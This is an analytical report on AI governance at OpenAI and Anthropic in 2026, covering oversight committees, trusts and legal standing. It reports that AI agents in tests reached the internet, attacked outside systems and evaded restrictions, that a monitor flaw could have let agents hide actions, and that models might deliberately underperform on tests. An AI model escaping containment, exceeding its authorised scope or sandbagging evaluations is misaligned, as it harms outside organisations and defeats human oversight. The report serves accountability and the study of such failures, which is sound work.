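| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI decided | Public evidence that the SSC knew | Source |
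|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate tests were exchanging messages; by May 26, models had reached the open internet | No halt reported; staff did not understand the significance of the messages | None | Not For Private Gain; Metz and Stone |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation | Responders advised that stopping it "was not required" | None | Not For Private Gain |
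| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 | None | Not For Private Gain |
| Mid-July | OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week | None until OpenAI identified its models as the cause | None | Not For Private Gain |
| July 21 | OpenAI had identified its own models as the attackers | It disclosed the incident and began an investigation | Yes: OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation | Not For Private Gain |
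| August 26 | OpenAI's investigators identified missed signals | It published its report and a plan to prevent a recurrence | No public account of what the SSC had known before the attack | Not For Private Gain; Metz and Stone |
| September 16 | Further incidents were emerging | It published a framework for disclosing incidents | None | Hindustan Times |

The committee may have been aware despite the lack of public evidence, because its minutes are private and someone may have told Kolter informally. But in September, with both August reports available, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether OpenAI had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain its models. The committee's only recorded role began after the attack. That role was awkward, because an investigation into why OpenAI missed the signals should also cover what the committee knew and whether it had asked the right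 questions.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees had emailed top executives a more general warning months earlier, saying that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

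According to the same story, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. Altman, the only manager on either of OpenAI's boards, may therefore have known little about the problem. Kolter has a right to see what managers regularly send the Group's board, but that would not have helped if they hadn't told that board about the problem either.

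The staff who saw the messages in May did not understand their significance, and a part-time director with a one-page summary might not have done any better. But the committee could have asked simpler questions, such as whether OpenAI's safety monitors were running on its most dangerous tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not cover the evaluations involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

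The decision to resume testing on July 7 is the hardest to defend. By then, staff knew that models had reached the internet in May, responders had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, and agents had crashed a server. Someone had to decide that a patch was enough to resume. If OpenAI had needed the committee's approval to restart tests after such a failure, the directors would have had to make that decision themselves, a few days before the attack.

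### The Critical decision and Astra

On August 7, while the investigation was under way, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, for cyber capabilities. It required stricter security for work on Astra and on cyber models, and on August 18 it said that many training and testing jobs were still on hold until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, named Astra its first Critical cyber model on September 1, and began releasing it on September 3.

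The framework had no safeguards written for the Critical level. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and had planned to update it again before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising its protections, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. According to the campaigners' summary, the framework also calls for OpenAI to stop development once a model reaches Critical, so OpenAI needed to explain publicly why restarting training was consistent with that rule.

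The missing standard made the SSC's job harder, although OpenAI did slow down before it made the final determination, and nobody could have listed every suitable protection in 2025. Directors or their advisers can check whether each safeguard on a written list is in place and works, but without a list they have to judge whether the managers' new plan is adequate, probably on evidence those managers prepared. OpenAI also had not updated the framework's text to reflect the restructuring, and the text did not mention that the committee could require safeguards or stop a release.

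OpenAI announced each step as its own decision. Under the framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes the technical judgements about thresholds and safeguards. There appears to be no public record of an SSC vote on the Critical designation, the training restart or the release. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee reviews major models before release, so it probably reviewed Astra too, but what it asked for is unknown.

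The SSC's role in decisions to hold models back is also unclear. By September 25, OpenAI had said it would pause other training and tool-using work on its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The SSC can require OpenAI to shelve a model, but neither the company's reported statements nor other public evidence shows whether the committee demanded this decision, approved it or only heard about it afterwards.

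OpenAI has a second safety policy with more legal force but a narrower scope. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties. The new framework mainly covers models in external use, and some internal use where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's stricter promises about internal models are therefore mostly outside the California law's penalties, so enforcing them depends more on the SSC.

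### Staff who work for the committee

The simplest remedy would be to give the SSC its own staff, since its members are part-time and nobody at the Foundation is known to work full-time on overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced mostly run grant programmes and general operations.

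The committee's contacts inside the company have also been changing. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before it. Directors who relied on those people would have had to find out who could now answer their questions.

The Foundation could afford to hire its own specialists instead of asking OpenAI Group to supply them. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and twenty specialists at $1 million each would take up at most 2% of that. Such a team could sample test logs, repeat important evaluations and check that monitors were switched on.

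Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, adds to its technical expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because outsiders can verify little of what it has done.

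### A duty to report incidents

Even a well-staffed committee can miss an incident if nobody has to report it. OpenAI's plan after the attack included a more centralised process for responding to incidents. In its September 16 framework, OpenAI also promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Hindustan Times reported. That promise would have covered the messages staff saw in May. But it concerns telling the public, and there is no mention in the available accounts of any duty to tell the SSC first, or at all.

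A reporting rule would need to be selective. California alleges that OpenAI told the state attorney general's office of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. Five part-time directors could not investigate every case, and a long list might hide the few that matter.

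OpenAI could instead notify the committee within a day when a model reaches a system outside its test or when staff discover that a required monitor was off, and cover minor incidents in a monthly summary. Under the one-day rule, the SSC would have heard about the models' internet access by about May 27, more than six weeks before the attack. It might still have let testing continue, but there would have been a record of its reasons.

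Employees also need a way to reach the committee when their managers disagree with them. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, they can report violations of safety laws, intentional breaches of the company's rules on safe development, testing or use, and other kinds of misconduct. An employee who thinks a rule is too weak, or that a test should stop even though nobody has broken a rule, may not see the problem as misconduct. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring had this kind of concern.

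OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, which may have discouraged others from speaking up. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security officers found that some had used disappearing messages. The researchers said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

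The public evidence doesn't settle that dispute. Either way, staff may now be less sure which conversations with outsiders are safe. The three also wrote a letter urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to continue working with outside researchers. KJZZ says the letter went to the company's safety leadership, while TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says it went to board members. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. If directors received the letter, it is one of the few known cases of safety staff addressing them without going through managers, though the three had already lost their jobs.

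### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a more permanent channel in his 2023 article *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior managers and report directly to the board. They check whether the staff who run safety tests and approve releases are following the rules, and whether the rules work. Schuett argues that they could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

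At OpenAI, an auditor might have compared the company's public statements about monitoring its internal AI systems with a list of every test then running. The auditor would probably have found that the monitors did not cover the cyber evaluations, without needing to predict what the agents would do or understand the messages they were exchanging.

Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down, that managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI because few people can assess the newest safety methods, and many of those people work for the developers.

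OpenAI would also have to choose which board the auditors report to. The restructuring agreements require the Group's board to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, though Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. Audit teams usually report to such a committee, but the SSC would be the better choice for audits of model development because its only duty is to the mission. The Group would receive a copy of the audit reports so that managers could fix the problems found.

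### The embedded assessors

OpenAI has so far preferred outside reviewers. On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, who work inside the company for a limited period. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said this arrangement also supported its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

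Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. This training method rewards a model for successful results. Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training and helps researchers correct problems.

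These questions are useful and the assessors are credible, but none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. A planned second assessment by Transluce in early 2027 comes closer to what the SSC needs, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

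The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people to the list, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

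OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, since the same evaluators may work with its competitors. But this explains some of the limits better than others. An employee is less likely to report an ignored warning if OpenAI must join the conversation, even if the warning contains no trade secrets.

Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, no assessor reports to the SSC. The committee could presumably use the Foundation's access rights to request the findings, but receiving each full report automatically, before OpenAI redacts the public version, would be safer.

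The protocols in OpenAI's announcement cover oversight and dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. The published commentary mentions no outside arbitrator, and Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for keeping the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The SSC could reasonably hear appeals against such refusals, but the published commentary doesn't say that it has this role.

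Apollo's publication terms are better than the ones OpenAI used before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

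Transluce's terms are stricter because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the public might not learn of a similar problem from Transluce's assessment.

An earlier pilot shows how much a published summary can leave out. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI had used its right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its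 production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

No public account shows whether the SSC received the 61 pages. They would have been useful in late August, when OpenAI was deciding whether its monitoring was strong enough to restart training and release Astra. The new assessments came too late for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the day after announcing them.

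### The missing annual report

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could have answered many of these questions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by the end of November. OpenAI must report at least once a year, so it might argue that it has until the end of 2026, though that would be a generous reading of a promise made in October 2025.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover in its report when and why the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money the committee had, and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a share listing. The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply by describing the Foundation's grants at length and the committee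 only briefly.

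## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), Anthropic's outside overseer, holds one special share in the company and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. This power is broader but less direct than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a particular release. Any influence the trust has over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes mainly through those four directors. A second special share, created when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, gives the company's founders control of most other stockholder votes.

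### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the responsible development of AI against profit. In 2023, Anthropic argued that this freedom was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. A director could lawfully vote to hold back a dangerous model but might lose their seat at the next election. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it called a different kind of stockholder, with votes but no financial stake.

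The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a purpose rather than specific beneficiaries. That purpose matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects, so they cannot ignore profit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust. The directors and chief executive can therefore influence who supervises them, but they cannot vote on it. The short terms make it easy to drop a poor trustee, but they could also discourage trustees from disagreeing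 with one another.

### From one director to four

The trust holds a special share, called a Class T share. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

The trust got there in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had seven seats. The trust's other directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and the technology executive Jay Kreps, on the count of loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. (Anthropic's announcement did not specify who had appointed Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination.)

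The trust's majority on the board ended in May, when Kreps resigned, and by early October the trust had still not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors chose. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the two groups had disagreed about releasing a risky model, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

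### The founders' share

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, amended it on November 2 and priced its shares at $83 each. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

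The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board. The main change was Class F, a single share owned by Founder LLC, whose members are the Amodeis and five other co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this was the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes.

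The number of votes that Class F carries grows in proportion to the number of ordinary Class A shares. If the public and other Class A holders have 10 billion votes between them, the founders' Class F share has about 10.04 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

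Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Without a majority, the share's votes generally split in proportion to the Class A votes. The arrangement is set to end if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days. Anthropic would then take back the share without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus on a small Lebanese news site. The trust would keep its own share and its right to appoint directors.

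| | 2023 description | 2026 prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Who elects the others | Stockholders, with one seat for recent investors | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the vote going to the founders |
| General stockholder votes | No special share for the founders | 50.1% for the founders, 49.9% for Class A |
| Employees | No separate class of stock | Class E shares, with votes on a few matters |
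| Trust's role in daily business | Not expected to intervene | No authority over daily management or strategy |

Because the trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust is meant to limit managers, but the exemption has allowed one to join a committee that would otherwise have consisted of outsiders.

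### If the trust wants to remove a director

If the trustees conclude that one of their four directors has ignored warnings about a new model, they can use the Class T share to vote the director out and elect a replacement. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in that vote.

Removing a director may become harder after Class F ends, because the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. In Delaware, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The trust would need such a provision to keep its current freedom to remove directors without cause.

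An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus doesn't give the trust that power either. To remove the chief executive, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to dismiss him, or replace those who refused and hope that the new directors agreed.

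With only three of its board seats filled, the trust could not be sure of winning a vote to dismiss the chief executive, because a three-to-three tie would leave him in place. Even if he were dismissed, he would remain a director, unlike Altman in 2023, because the trust has no vote on his board seat.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was one of the trust's aims, but that she could still imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

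### If founders and employees want to change the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an important change to the trust. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also impose it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", because the structure was an experiment and might need correcting. The supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages.

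The charter itself protects the trust fairly well. Loops read the September 2026 version as barring stockholders from turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Delaware law also requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Loops inferred that any way to override the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

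The prospectus showed more clearly who could use such a power. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees' Class E shares have no financial value and carry votes only on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), which presumably include changes to the trust.

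The founders and employees would therefore prevail if enough of them agreed. Requiring employees' support is a safeguard against a change that benefits only the founders, but it would be much less useful in a dispute over a popular chief executive. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so even a 90% threshold might not have saved that board. Anthropic's employees could help reverse the trust's decision by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's did.

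### If outside stockholders want to change it

Outside stockholders would almost certainly lose a general vote. The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of it, and the founders own some of those shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but in Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

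If the founders' share counts towards the failsafe's supermajority, the outsiders can't reach even half the vote without it, but they would have a chance if the founders split. Suppose three founders want to weaken the trust, three do not and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the founders' share would generally divide 60 to 40 too, and the proposal would get 60% overall. That would pass an ordinary resolution, but probably not change the trust.

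There is a reasonable case for letting somebody overrule the trustees. In Fortune (2026), a critic of the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever owned, complained that board members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed." Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so without a failsafe a group with poor judgement could stay in charge indefinitely.

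The founders, who can most easily overrule the trust, have a lot of money at stake. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave them about $4 billion. That pledge weakens their motive to put profit first, but they may also believe that Anthropic should win the AI race, and the trust was supposed to be a check on that belief too.

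### What trustees and directors see

The trust must get advance notice of some major decisions. According to loops, these include transferring most of the company's shares or a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic planned to hand such a model to another company, the trustees could ask their directors to oppose it, or replace them if there was time, but they could not veto the transfer.

The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust. Morley and colleagues call this a broad power, but trustees still have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger on one point, because the OpenAI Foundation decides what is reasonable if the two sides disagree.

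The trust gets more regular information through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the current version, Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its models. The trust can reportedly ask for an outside review of a risk report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings. An approved reviewer could tell the trustees about tests that staff never ran. But if the review covers only the finished report, the trustees will still learn about an incident only when managers recognise it as one.

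The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected and neither of whom is a founder. KSL's account of the prospectus doesn't mention a power to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. The full board can stop a release, but that takes a majority of the directors, while OpenAI's committee can act alone.

### The end of the promise to pause

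The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP was an early test of whether the trust would protect a safety commitment. In the first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, reports that people compared the policy to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the sirens safely.

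On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its safety policy that dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company therefore no longer had to pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

The original policy let the board change the RSP after consulting the trust, so the trustees were supposed to advise but had no veto. Their advice in February does not appear to be public. They also had less influence over the board then than two months later, because Narasimhan had not yet joined and, according to loops' list of directors, the trust had elected no more than three of the other directors.

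The trustees might have agreed with the change, since if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and the world might be no safer. If they disagreed, the trust's failure to get the pledge restored after April is harder to explain. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trust to deal with issues such as making sure that leaders carefully evaluated future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting the race to market first. The pause pledge was close to the centre of that issue. Either the trustees accepted the new policy, or they didn't consider it serious enough to replace directors over, or they tried privately to change it and failed.

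On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, from which Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic would delay its own unsafe models, not that it would slow down for the industry's sake. But the February rewrite had weakened the written rule on such delays.

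### Models that entered outside systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident.

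At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These were significant steps, but there appears to be no public record of the trustees or the safety and risk committee ordering or approving them, or investigating what had gone wrong. The company might have briefed both groups in private. OpenAI at least announced that its own committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

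If the incidents began in April, more than three months passed before Anthropic disclosed them. The trustees should have asked when staff first noticed, when the directors heard and whether testing continued in between. The notice rights that loops describes cover transfers of models and shares, not a model breaking into another organisation's computers. Unless the RSP or a private agreement required Anthropic to report such incidents, the trust would have had to rely on a briefing or its own questions to learn about them.

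Embedded evaluators could give the trustees another source of information. Amodei proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic would accept evaluators but held that the other steps needed the whole industry.

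This commitment is useful and led Altman to match it at OpenAI. How much it strengthens the trust depends on whether the evaluators can report to the trustees without going through managers. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had mistakenly connected a test to the open internet could tell the engineers, who would fix it. But only the trustees or directors could do much about a chief executive who kept ignoring such findings.

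### Whether the trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the trust is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement and that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to know that it was powerless. The worry at the time was mainly about big investors such as Amazon and Google, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how large a majority stockholders would need to override the trust.

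Later disclosures answer part of this and show that "powerless" is too strong a word for the trust. The trust has elected directors, and the prospectus confirms that it can remove them and that it chooses most of the board. Loops found nothing in the September charter that would let other stockholders override the trust. The new share classes also keep Amazon and Google from using their Class N shares to vote it out.

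But the disclosures also confirm Mowshowitz's main suspicion, that other people can overrule the trustees. They make it clearer that the founders can do this with the employees' help. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left. If he is right, the trust may be a better safeguard against future managers than against the current ones.

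The Trust's record doesn't show how strong it is. The trustees are not known to have removed a director, and nobody is known to have tried to overrule them. This could mean that Anthropic's leaders and the trustees agree on most things, or that the trustees avoid fights they expect to lose. Public opposition to a release would be much better evidence of the Trust's strength than another appointment, but even a strong trust might never need to oppose a release publicly if managers took its views seriously.

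### Who can judge the thresholds

By late October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled, and none of the trustees was a professional AI safety researcher. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

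The original trustees included an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who stepped down in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute and is now on OpenAI's committee. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, had left the trust a few months earlier to avoid conflicts of interest. People who understand the technology best are often in demand elsewhere, and their other jobs can rule them out as trustees.

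The lack of specialists matters because applying an RSP threshold is a technical judgement. If a model fails a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few attempts, poor instructions or the wrong tools. It may also have deliberately underperformed after detecting the test. Stubbs would know how to question an experiment, and Fontaine would understand who might want such a weapon, but neither background includes training in how to get the best performance out of a language model.

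Trustees don't apply the thresholds themselves, so they could make up for a lack of expertise by electing directors who understand them, but it isn't clear that they have. Narasimhan has the closest experience, because a drug company also has to judge a product's safety from its own tests. In his industry, though, a government regulator checks the results before the product goes on sale. The trust could appoint people who have run dangerous-capability tests to the empty trustee and board seats, or hire a few who answer only to the trustees.

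Better judges would still apply thresholds that Anthropic sets for itself and can amend, as it did with the pause pledge. If a model is about to cross a threshold that calls for costly safeguards, the board can approve the safeguards, delay the model or change the threshold. The trustees can object to a change in the threshold and replace the directors who made it, but the model may already be on sale by then.

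Anthropic is not publicly known to have an AGI trigger in its contracts, though many of its agreements with partners are private. The closest known term is the charter's requirement to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Like an AGI trigger, this requirement depends on what a model can do, and someone has to decide what counts as "sufficiently capable". But reaching that level doesn't change anyone's payments or rights to the technology.

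## Who can enforce a mission commitment: Musk v. Altman and the attorneys general

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but very few people have standing (the legal right to sue) if its board neglects that mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, spent more than two years trying to enforce what he called its founding promises. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke those promises. California sued OpenAI that November, but the suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on laws that would apply equally to a company with no mission.

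### Who has standing

| Who | What they can enforce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A charity's use of its assets, and agreements it signs with the state | One official decides whether to act |
| PBC stockholders | The directors' duty to balance profit, affected people and the public benefit | They need a minimum holding |
| Parties to a contract | Its terms | They can agree to drop a term, as Microsoft and OpenAI did |
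| Donors | Occasionally, the purpose of a gift | They usually lose any say once they have given the money |
| The public | Usually nothing | They can only petition the attorney general |

Section 367 of Delaware's corporate code lets stockholders sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock once the company is listed. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026, so at that price a holder of about 24,100 shares could sue. OpenAI's threshold would also fall to $2 million if it listed. But these stockholders are investors, and they seem more likely to sue a board for giving up profit than for releasing a dangerous model.

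A private person who wants to sue a charity in the state's name needs the attorney general's permission, called relator status. Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for this status, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office also declined to join Musk's own lawsuit because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest.

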